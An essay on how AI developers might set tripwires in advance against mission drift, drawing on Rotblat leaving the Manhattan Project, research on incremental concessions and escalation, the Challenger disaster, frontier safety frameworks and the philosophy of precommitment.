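# Deciding in Advance When an AI Project Has Drifted Too Far

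## What it means to set a stopping point in advance

People who begin a risky project can decide beforehand what would make them stop. They can name a customer they won't serve, or a danger they won't keep building towards, and write down what they will do if they face either one. A *tripwire* is a condition named in advance that, once met, triggers a response also named in advance. AI companies have made many promises of roughly this kind about weapons, surveillance and models too dangerous to keep developing. The problem is older than AI, and one of the clearest examples is a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb.

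### Rotblat at Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat realised in Poland in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German physicists would have fewer scruples. By the time Germany overran Poland that September, he was in England, and he justified the work by reasoning that if Hitler might get the bomb, the other side needed one too, so that it could threaten to retaliate and nobody would use either. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes Rotblat's 1985 essay on this, which describes stopping a German bomb from being used as the "sole purpose" of the work. Rotblat added that he had never envisaged using the Allied bomb, even against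 Germany.

Early in 1944 Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, at Los Alamos, New Mexico. His reason for being there began to weaken almost at once. He saw how enormous an effort the Americans needed, even with their resources intact, and concluded that Germany was very unlikely to manage it while losing a war. *Rotblat Account*, a later part of the same essay, also describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany.

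Rotblat stayed anyway, since he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told him that according to intelligence reports Germany was not working on a bomb. He asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The US Department of Energy history office's page *Joseph Rotblat* calls him the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to walk away for moral reasons.

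Almost all of this comes from Rotblat himself, decades later. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he insisted that Chadwick brought the news in October, but the Department of Energy puts it in November. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers he left behind are inconsistent with some aspects of his account. The exact dates are too uncertain to rely on, but the order of events is more reliable: he had doubts, then he got the news about Germany, then he asked to leave.

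### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason, and it had stopped applying to them too. He gathered their explanations for staying from conversations before he left and long afterwards. The most common was scientific curiosity. Having come this far, they wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and they would join the debate about using the bomb after it had been tested. Others thought that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives, and put the question off until peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists were the minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let somebody else decide what became of their work.

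The argument about Japan is serious, and it's hard to blame anyone for being moved by it in 1945. But it was a new argument, and it led people who had joined so that nobody would use the bomb to support using it. The mistake seems to have been that hardly anyone noticed when the first reason ran out and asked whether the second was good enough.

In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, an edited BBC interview from 1981, the physicist Richard Feynman said he had joined the Manhattan Project because the Germans were a danger. He then worked very hard, as everyone did, and when Germany lost, "not the singlest thought came to my mind" about whether to carry on. He called it immoral that he had not kept his original reason in mind.

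Robert Wilson, who headed the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, is an odder case. He organised meetings there about what the bomb would mean for civilisation. Lamperti (2012) recounts in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* that the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued at these meetings that work should continue even after Germany's defeat, because the world had to see the weapon to find ways of countering it. Wilson came to agree. Yet twenty-five years later he wrote that when Germany fell, it had never occurred to him to re-examine his own part in the work, and that he regretted not leaving. Perhaps his memory had simplified things, or perhaps a person can discuss the ethics of a project at length without ever considering whether to keep working on it.

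### The five parts of a tripwire

To work, a stopping point set in advance needs a condition, evidence that would show the condition has been met, a person who judges that evidence, a response, and someone who can enforce the response. Rotblat had some of these.

Nothing in Rotblat's accounts suggests that he told himself in 1939, "I will leave when Germany gives up." But his reason for joining was so narrow that it worked nearly the same way. Someone with other reasons for building the bomb would still have had those when the German threat was gone. Having such a narrow reason also had a drawback. Groves's remark was arguably the best evidence anyone could have had that the project was no longer what Rotblat took it for, since Groves was in charge. Yet Jeremy Bernstein, who corresponded with Rotblat, reported in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that Rotblat left because of the news about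 Germany, not because of the remark. His condition concerned German physicists, not an American general's other plans, so he worked on for more than half a year after the remark.

Rotblat got the evidence about Germany by luck, because his friend Chadwick had access to secret intelligence. An Allied intelligence mission called Alsos had followed the armies into Europe to find out how far German nuclear research had got, but Lamperti notes that nobody passed its findings to the scientists at Los Alamos. Rotblat also hadn't decided how much proof he needed. For most of 1944 he thought a German bomb improbable but treated the remaining doubt as a reason to continue. AI developers face the same difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing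 would show a model had passed a danger level. Somebody has to decide in advance whether being unable to rule this out counts as passing the level.

Rotblat was his own judge, so he decided quickly. His response was to leave, which was more or less within his power. Leaving ended his participation but did not affect the project, and he never expected Groves to shut it down.

Rotblat had only his conscience to hold him to his decision. No one would have penalised him for staying, and he was under pressure to stay. Chadwick thought a departure would cause trouble with the Americans. Rotblat also needed permission from the security officers, who produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the agents had invented much of it. The officers let him go but forbade him to tell anyone why (on pain of arrest, according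 to Bernstein), and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. So the one scientist who had acted on the reason they all shared could not mention it to the others. Wilson said years later that he knew of nobody who had stopped.

Government rules can lack an enforcer too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that US Executive Order 14,409 on AI recognises the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones) but does not specify who may order a halt to their deployment.

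### Drift and precommitment

The change in the bomb's purpose is an example of *mission drift*, in which a project's use or conduct moves away from the purpose for which people began it. Management scholars use the phrase a little differently. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define it as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. One of their examples is lenders who set out to serve the poor, then make larger and larger loans until most of their customers are better-off people. Another is Facebook, whose leaders responded to public criticism over privacy partly by announcing a new mission statement.

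The Facebook example shows why the difference in definition matters. If drift is a gap between conduct and image, a company can close it by changing the image. Anyone writing a tripwire wants to prevent that, so they have to measure drift against the original purpose. The *baseline* is what people compare a new step against, and it can be either the original position or the last step they accepted. If it is the last accepted step, a project can move far from its original position through *incremental concessions*, small departures that people accept one at a time because each differs little from the one before.

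Grimes and colleagues also argue that drift can be good for an organisation, because its original purpose may no longer suit its circumstances. That seems right, and it is a real objection to holding a project to its founding purpose for ever, but a much weaker objection to making people notice that the purpose has changed and defend the new one openly.

*Precommitment* goes a step further by restricting or penalising one's own later choices, because one expects to choose worse later. Someone who hands over the car keys before the first drink is precommitting. A tripwire doesn't require this, since a manager can write down a clear condition and still ignore it when it is met. Rotblat hadn't precommitted, and he wrote that because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation. In his experience, moral concepts "seem to get thrown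 overboard once military action starts."

### What a tripwire is not

Organisations also write down goals and value statements, which are easy to confuse with tripwires. "Deter a German bomb" was a goal, and it worked as a stopping point for Rotblat only because he noticed when there was nothing left to deter. A value statement is vaguer still. Grimes and colleagues quote Citigroup's mission: "We responsibly provide financial services that enable growth and economic progress." It's hard to think of an event that would oblige anyone at the bank to admit they had broken it.

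A *red line* is a use or act that a developer says it will refuse whatever the benefit. In 2018, for instance, Google promised not to design or deploy AI in weapons built mainly to injure people. A red line comes closer to a stopping point set in advance because it has both a condition and a response, which is refusal. However, it usually lacks a plan for what to do if someone crosses it, including who is supposed to find out.

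Some companies promise to weigh benefits against harms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the safety policies of twelve companies, calls this heavily hedged. The wording lets xAI choose not to shut the system down, and whether a risk is unjustifiable depends on how much the company wants the benefit at the time. Like xAI, most of the twelve companies had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if their safety measures fell short, and the four best policies earned only half marks on that question.

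In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, argues that people should keep a pledge even when doing so harms them personally. Turner defines a principle as something people commit to in advance so that they can't later talk themselves out of it, however attractive the benefits look by then. By that definition, a promise to weigh the pros and cons is not a principle, because it lets people talk themselves into the project.

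People who weigh whether to continue as a project unfolds can respond to facts that nobody foresaw, as the scientists who thought about the war with Japan did. Someone who sets a stopping point in advance deliberately gives up some of that flexibility, betting that they will judge better early on, before the project has money and momentum behind it, than they would later.

### Use, capability and conduct

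Developers can attach a tripwire to how customers use the product, what the model can do, or how the organisation itself behaves.

DeepMind's founders set a limit on how their technology could be used when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use. More often a developer puts such limits in a *usage policy*, its published rules on what customers may do with its models. *"All lawful use" terms* do nearly the opposite, letting a government customer use a model for any purpose the law permits. Limits on use are easy to understand, but to apply them the developer has to know what its customers are doing, and a customer whose work is secret won't disclose it.

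Criteria about capability avoid that problem because the developer can test the model directly, without waiting for someone to misuse it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers models that could open up unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and the response is to halt further development. A promise like this, which links a stated ability to stated safeguards or a delay, is called an *if-then commitment*. The hard part is then designing the tests and deciding what counts as passing one.

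*Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Such a promise becomes a tripwire for conduct once somebody adds what will happen if a company takes the access away. It has an advantage over the other examples because the evaluators would know about a breach as soon as they were locked out.

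A company can satisfy one kind of criterion and fail another. A model well below every capability threshold might still help an army choose targets, and a company with harmless customers might deny its evaluators access. Rotblat's condition concerned a rival's programme, so it doesn't fit neatly under any of the three headings, but it may be worth copying. A developer that justifies its work by citing a more dangerous competitor could write down, at the start, what news about the competitor would remove that justification and how it expects to learn of it.

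## How small concessions add up

Most of the scientists at Los Alamos seem never to have decided to change their aim from deterring Hitler to defeating Japan. The aim changed while they went on with the next piece of physics. Many people think projects usually drift this way, because everyone compares each new step with the one before it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes a soldier from Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees. At first, she thought it was pretty bad to see someone naked with underwear on their head. The next day she saw something worse, and then, she said, "it seems like the day before was not so bad."

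Researchers have proposed several explanations for how small concessions add up. Some have much better evidence than others, and the simplest doesn't involve psychology.

### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Suppose a project changes in ten steps, each taking it one unit further from where it began. A unit might be a slightly more sensitive customer or a slightly weaker safeguard. A reviewer checks every step and objects to any jump of three units or more.

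Suppose a reviewer would accept a change of two units but refuse a change of three, and they receive ten proposals that each move a project one unit further from its starting point. If they compare each proposal with the last state they accepted, they see a change of only one unit each time, so they approve all ten and the project ends up ten units from where it started. If they compare each proposal with the starting point instead, they refuse the third and the project stays two units away.

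If each step has size *s* and the reviewer's limit is *L*, a reviewer with a moving baseline never objects as long as *s* is smaller than *L*. With a fixed baseline, the reviewer objects at the first step *k* for which *k* × *s* reaches *L*. For example, if the limit is three units and each step is one unit, the reviewer refuses the third step. Halving the steps would delay the refusal until the sixth, but the project still couldn't reach three units.

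A reviewer with a moving baseline becomes more permissive by reviewing more often. If the first reviewer looked only at every third step, the project would have moved three units since the last approval, and they would refuse. Yet a company could point to the more frequent reviews as a sign of its care.

The reviewer in this example applies a sensible-looking rule correctly ten times, without being weak-willed or dishonest. But the example assumes that every step goes in the same direction. If half of them went back towards the start, the moving baseline would do little harm, so for the harm to build up, something such as money or a competitor has to keep pushing the project one way. The fixed baseline also has a drawback, because the reviewer refuses the third step even if circumstances have changed and three units is now the right place to be.

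The psychological question is whether real people judge like the first reviewer. Some psychologists also make the stronger claim that taking one step changes a person so that they mind the next one less.

The experiment people most often cite about reviewers comes from *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, 2009). Participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar, and the paper reports that they approved inflated estimates more often when the inflation grew gradually than when it came all at once. In 2023, an investigation at Harvard Business School, where Gino was a professor, concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which the journals have retracted. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. The investigation made no finding on the 2009 paper. Its conclusion may well be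 true, but the experiment shouldn't count as evidence until researchers with no connection to Gino repeat it and publish their data.

### Agreeing to a small request first

In one of the best-known psychological experiments on small steps, reported in *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours, go through the cupboards and classify everything in them. Of the 36 women who had answered the soap questions, 19 agreed (53%). Of another 36 who received only the second request, 8 agreed (22%).

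In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed if they had first signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, even though the petition had nothing to do with driving and a different person made the second request. The researchers suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. If so, conceding on one subject could make people more willing to concede on another.

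Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and later studies have found it much less effective than the original experiment did. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found a correlation of .17, even in the best conditions, between making a small request first and getting agreement to the larger one. That is roughly equivalent to 58 people in 100 agreeing after a small request and 42 in 100 agreeing without one, a much smaller gap than the 59 percentage points in the lawn-sign experiment. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of the original study in Poland and Ukraine. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and it had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

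The 1984 meta-analysis also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, so that people feel they are helping a good cause. A developer who takes on a defence contract may feel that, or may just want the money. The result also depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. If people change because they infer something about themselves from having helped, then paying them should weaken the effect, since they can attribute their behaviour to the payment. Companies are nearly always paid for the first step, so this mechanism probably explains less about them than its fame suggests.

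### Milgram's thirty switches

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. A man in another room had to memorise pairs of words. Each time he made a mistake, the experimenter told the volunteer to give him an electric shock, using the next of thirty switches that rose in steps of 15 volts from 15 to 450. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the first study that Milgram published, 26 of 40 men continued to the 450-volt switch.

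The psychologist Steven Gilbert pointed out in 1981 that Milgram's obedience experiment looks like the foot-in-the-door technique repeated thirty times. The first shock is very mild. Anyone who has just given 285 volts and balks at 300 has to explain, at least to themselves, why the extra 15 volts matter.

Milgram's basic finding has held up well. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) repeated one version of the experiment with 70 adults, but stopped at 150 volts to spare them distress. The learner first protested out loud at that point, and 79% of Milgram's volunteers who went past it had continued to the end, at 450 volts. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a review of the replications, 70% of Burger's participants were ready to go on past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's, a difference that was not statistically significant. If 79% of that 70% had also kept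 going, about 55% would have reached 450 volts. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reported that in Poland, 90% of 80 participants pressed all ten switches the researchers used.

Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, told half of their 40 participants that they would swap places with the learner afterwards. This gave them a selfish reason to go easy, but 18 of those 20 pressed every switch, compared with 17 of the 20 who expected no swap.

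Gilbert's claim was about why people obey, and all of this shows only that they do. The obvious test of his claim is to start some people at a severe shock and see whether more of them refuse. Grzyb and Doliński have run experiments of that kind, and in 2017 they wrote that the small-steps explanation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet." People who cite Milgram as proof that small steps lead people to do terrible things usually overlook this gap in the evidence.

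In one version of his obedience experiment, Milgram let the volunteers choose the level of each shock, and only 2.5% went up to the maximum. The same small steps were available to them, but no experimenter was telling them to go higher. Small steps may make it easier to keep going, but someone or something still has to push people to continue.

Dominic Packer (2008) reanalysed eight of Milgram's experiments and found that volunteers were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. The voltage rose by the same amount at that step as at every other, but the demand to leave was new. This is some of the more encouraging evidence for tripwires, because it suggests that people notice a change in kind much more readily than a change in amount.

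#### Why people obeyed

In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 volunteers in all, and found that 43.6% continued to the final shock. They identified eight features that made a difference, including how directive the experimenter was, how close the learner was and whether other people urged the volunteer to disobey. They couldn't test whether the size of each increase in shock mattered, because Milgram used the same increases throughout.

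A newer theory is that volunteers obeyed because defying a scientist to his face felt rude and they were afraid of a scene. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) cites an analysis by Künstler that supports this. In versions where a volunteer could stop without a direct clash, an average of 11.25% completed the shocks, compared with 54.61% where stopping meant a confrontation. These versions differed in other ways too, so confrontation may not explain the whole gap. If the theory is even partly right, a developer would do well to have work stop by default when a condition is met, so that someone has to argue for starting again. An engineer who privately thinks the project has gone too far would then not have to begin the argument.

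Other psychologists think that obedient volunteers believed in what they were doing, which would mean they did not slide into obedience through small concessions. *Shock Treatment* sets out this view and compares the volunteers with Nazi officials, whom historians increasingly describe as committed to their cause rather than blindly following orders. *Becoming a teacher* disputes this view because volunteers were visibly stressed and needed prodding, which would be odd if they were enthusiastic. It also cites a recent experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test as when they thought it was science. That seems to be a serious problem for the idea that they obeyed out of devotion to science, though people can be devoted to other things.

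### Lies that grow

Experiments on dishonesty come closer to supporting the stronger claim that taking one step changes the person who takes it. *The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies in which people had repeated chances to cheat. In the basic design, participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores, so they could lie. The reward for lying rose gradually over several rounds for some participants and jumped for others. Those who experienced the gradual increase were more likely to cheat when the stakes were highest.

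The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. Someone who has decided that a small lie hurts nobody has an excuse ready for a bigger one. In *Caution*, the UNC Kenan-Flagler business school's announcement, Welsh said these results were the first empirical evidence of small indiscretions leading to larger infractions.

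The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* also describes a test of a remedy, in which participants who thought about risks and bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat did not go on to cheat more. The remedy is cheap and easy to copy, but the idea drew on a 2011 paper that Gino co-wrote, which is a good reason to want an independent test.

Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) looked for the same pattern in the brain. They asked 80 volunteers to advise a partner about how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some rounds, the volunteers earned more by exaggerating, at their partner's expense. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review that covers the study, says that these self-serving lies grew over the rounds. Some of the volunteers did the task in a scanner, and the response in their amygdala, a part of the brain involved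 in emotion, fell as they kept lying. A bigger fall predicted a bigger increase in the next lie. The natural interpretation is that lying feels bad at first and people get used to it, though the amygdala has many functions and a scan can't directly show guilt.

Other researchers have found the opposite. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* describes an experiment in which dishonesty tended, if anything, to decline over time. The paper attributes the difference to Garrett and colleagues paying people for one round chosen at random, whereas this experiment paid for all the correct ones. That's a reasonable guess, but if it's right, the growth of dishonesty over time depends on how people are paid and isn't a general law of human nature.

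*We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, by Jacobs, describes four experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues that most directly challenge the idea that small concessions lead to large ones. Participants had the chance to bribe an official, some on a large scale straight away and others only after a smaller corrupt act. The first group was more likely to end up severely corrupt, possibly because people need only one excuse for one big act but must keep finding new ones for a series of smaller acts.

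These findings are hard to reconcile. Welsh's participants cheated alone and anonymously for small sums, while Köbis's played a game against a competitor, and perhaps some kinds of wrongdoing develop gradually while others happen suddenly. Either way, a developer who guards only against gradual change would be making a mistake, because a huge contract could tempt the company to drop its principles within days.

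The evidence for cognitive dissonance, a popular explanation of why people defend what they have already done, is also in question. The theory is that acting against one's beliefs causes discomfort, which people relieve by changing the beliefs. In the standard experiment, researchers get someone to argue for a position they dislike and then check whether they like it more. *When replication fails* (2024) draws on a replication study and a look at the wider literature, and concludes that there are substantial concerns about how reliable this kind of experiment is. People do make excuses for themselves, but whether the excuses then change their beliefs is less certain than textbooks used to suggest.

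### Putting more into a failing project

In all the experiments described so far, people go further while things are going smoothly. Escalation of commitment starts when a project is failing and the people who chose it respond by putting more into it.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Some students chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, while others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had done over the following five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money. Students who had inherited the same bad choice gave it about $9 million, and students whose division had done well gave it roughly the same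 amount.

The first group didn't obviously make a mistake, since a struggling division might need more research money than a healthy one. The organisational scholar Michael Bowen made a similar objection in 1987, arguing that students in such experiments face a real dilemma and may not be committing an error. But those who inherited the bad choice had the same figures and faced the same dilemma. The groups differed only in whose decision it had been, which apparently accounted for a gap of about $4 million.

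Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled more than three decades of this research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. People were more likely to persist if they were personally responsible for the original decision or had already invested a lot in it. This effect seems fairly dependable compared with the foot-in-the-door technique.

The effect also shows up outside the laboratory. Staw and Ha Hoang (1995) found that American professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after accounting for how well those players performed. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber (1999) retested this with more careful controls and still found the effect, though it was weaker. Basketball teams are a hard test because they play in public, keep excellent statistics and lose games if they play the wrong people.

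If this is right, the executive who approved a risky deployment is the wrong person to decide whether the early reports about it are bad enough to justify stopping it. But giving the decision to someone else can backfire. Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that tried to control escalation by monitoring risky loans more closely and moving them to different managers. The measures helped with the loans they were applied to, but the prospect of them made lending officers reluctant to classify loans as risky. If staff at an AI company know that a "dangerous" rating will take a project out of their hands, the company should expect some of them to avoid that rating by placing a model just below it.

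### Damage that became acceptable

The best-known case from a real organisation is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's boosters. The designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the O-rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the damage and concluded that the seal had enough margin to tolerate it, so the flights continued. More damage turned up on later flights, sometimes worse, and each time the engineers analysed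 it and widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to treat as normal what its own earlier standard would have classed as a fault.

Vaughan came to think that the managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule. They held the required reviews, filed the paperwork and reported the damage up the chain. This makes the case uncomfortable for anyone who designs such procedures, and it closely resembles the case of the reviewer who correctly approves ten steps in a row.

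Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. On an earlier flight, gas had burned about a third of the way through an O-ring, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design didn't allow for any burning, so the burning showed that something was wrong and there was no safety factor. They disagreed because the officials compared the damage with what they had grown used to, while Feynman compared it with the original design.

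The evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected unusual cold, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, and even then the O-rings had done badly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme for NASA, complained that the engineers were inventing new launch criteria on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Mulloy's complaint was unfair in the circumstances, but he had noticed a real weakness. Nobody had set a temperature limit for the joint earlier, when no launch was at stake, so the engineers had to come up with one overnight and defend it against people who wanted to fly.

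Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Under the original requirements, nothing was supposed to come off and strike the shuttle, but foam had been coming off for years and the shuttles had kept landing safely. The investigators noted the resemblance to Challenger.

Two cases at one agency don't show how common this is. People investigate disasters, but they rarely study teams that got used to a harmless fault or that noticed a problem in time and fixed it. Engineers also can't ground a fleet for every anomaly. Some departures from the original design are fine, and the engineers who thought so about the O-rings had done calculations to support their view.

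### From strangers in a laboratory to colleagues in a company

Most of the experiments put strangers together for an hour or so, for little money, and never ask them to meet again. A company keeps records, employs lawyers and has people who remember the original promise, all of which ought to help it notice drift. But its staff have salaries, friendships and share options at stake, so they have more to lose by objecting than Milgram's participants, whose careers didn't depend on the experimenter.

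Some findings don't carry over from one experiment to another. Haslam and colleagues found that group pressure to disobey reduced obedience across Milgram's studies. In Burger's experiment, participants who watched another person refuse to continue obeyed about as often as those who didn't. Milgram used two rebels and Burger used one, which may explain the difference. The experiments therefore don't clearly show whether someone who objects at an AI company can expect colleagues to follow.

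Staff turnover adds a problem that no one-hour experiment can reproduce. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural level and measured decline from there, so they overlooked most of the earlier losses. An engineer who joins an AI company this year will naturally take its current customers and rules as normal, without having had to get used to or excuse any earlier changes. In a fast-growing company, most of the staff may be in this position.

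Even without the famous experiments, the arithmetic, staff turnover and the records from NASA would be enough reason to worry about incremental concessions in organisations and to write down the starting point. The experiments on escalation add a reason to be careful about who judges the evidence. The foot-in-the-door studies and the work on growing lies are interesting, but they aren't a sound basis for a company's safeguards.

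### When the drift is deliberate

Sometimes people see where they are heading, though all of these explanations assume they don't. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), imagined a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which isn't really going in. Then he stands up, and no more of him is in the water than before. Then he starts wading about. The child knows what he is doing, but his parents may well be comparing each step only with the one before.

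An executive who wants a military contract that the staff would never accept might start with a harmless project and expand it. A customer could do the same to a developer. Freedman and Fraser's experiment also used this tactic, since the caller who asked about soap planned from the start to ask to look through people's cupboards.

Outside pressure can also lead a company to change its policy knowingly but reluctantly, as when a competitor takes the business or a government threatens to punish a refusal. An outsider who sees only the sequence of announcements, such as Google's successive changes to its weapons policy, can't tell whether the company planned the changes, gave in to outside pressure or drifted gradually, because each could produce the same sequence.

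Records from the time are the best way to find out whether a company planned its drift, slid into it gradually, or was responding to outside pressure. If early memos mention the eventual outcome, the company planned it. If they only ever discuss the next step, a gradual slide is more likely, although careful planners avoid putting their plans in writing. Timing also helps, because outside pressure should produce changes soon after an event such as a new government or a rival's contract, and at several companies at about the same time. People who are getting used to small concessions have no reason to change at the same time as their competitors.

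Changes in conditions could also help show whether a company drifted because of pressure or because its people got used to each concession. A company that gave way under pressure might go back once the pressure lifts, but people who have come to see the new position as normal would not want to. If drift came mainly from individuals getting used to concessions, replacing the leaders should slow it. This second test is weak, though, because new leaders may adopt their predecessors' baseline.

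Perhaps the most revealing test is to show people all at once how far they have moved from where they started. Someone who drifted there through small concessions should be surprised, and perhaps ashamed, as Feynman and Wilson were when they looked back, while someone who planned the change will have a justification ready. But memory is unreliable and surprise is easy to fake, so it would be better to run the test early, while people can still act on the result.

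The explanations can also be true of different people in the same project. In March 1944, many of the physicists still thought they were racing Germany. If Rotblat remembered the dinner correctly, Groves already regarded the bomb as a weapon against the Soviets, so for him the purpose hadn't drifted.

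## Should an earlier decision bind a later one?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he asks them to let him go. He does ask, and they tie him tighter. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both are the captain, and sailors normally follow the captain's latest order.

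Staff at a company with a tripwire face the same question if the leaders who wrote it later want to ignore it. The argument for siding with the earlier decision has four premises:

1. Later judgement will be distorted.
2. The earlier judgement was better placed to decide.
3. People can recognise the situation they bound themselves against when it comes.
4. Binding costs less than drift.

Ulysses had four advantages when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Circe had warned him what the Sirens' song would do, he gave the order while he was still out of earshot, he knew where the Sirens lived, and being tied up for a short time did him little harm. A company deciding in advance when an AI project has drifted too far rarely has all four.

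### How temptation changes judgement

Temptation can change what people think best, as well as lead them to act against it. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes the philosopher Richard Holton as saying that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement". For example, a smoker who has given up may persuade himself that this one cigarette is fine.

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes how a smoker who wants to quit might reason that one cigarette does hardly any harm and that he can still quit soon afterwards. That is true of every cigarette, so he can go on wanting to quit for years without doing it. A project that drifts through small concessions has much the same problem.

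People's preferences can reverse without any strong feeling. In *Ulises revisitado*, the political theorist Jon Elster describes a theory called hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward *t* days away at 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full worth, where *k* measures their impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 and someone can have $60 in ten days or $100 in twelve. Today the $60 is worth 60/11, or about $5.50, to them and the $100 is worth 100/13, or about $7.70, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On the tenth day the $60 is worth its full amount and the $100 is worth only 100/3, or about $33, so they take the $60, even though they have learned nothing new. If they had discounted by the same percentage every day, their preference would never have reversed.

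People also learn as they go along, which is a problem for the first premise. Anyone who calls a later judgement distorted merely because it differs from the earlier one has assumed what they needed to show.

People can't usually predict which way new evidence will change their minds, because if they could, they should have changed them already. So a manager who expects to feel better about a military contract by next year, but can't name anything they expect to learn about it, is probably predicting that their judgment will become distorted. This reasoning applies only to changes of mind that people can foresee, and even then the manager could be expecting their values to mature.

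### Binding people whose judgement is fine

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) made a case for binding policymakers that doesn't need the first premise. Suppose the government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, but if people do build there, its best option is to protect them with dams. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It has made the best choice available at each point and still ends up worse off than if it had banned the houses at the start.

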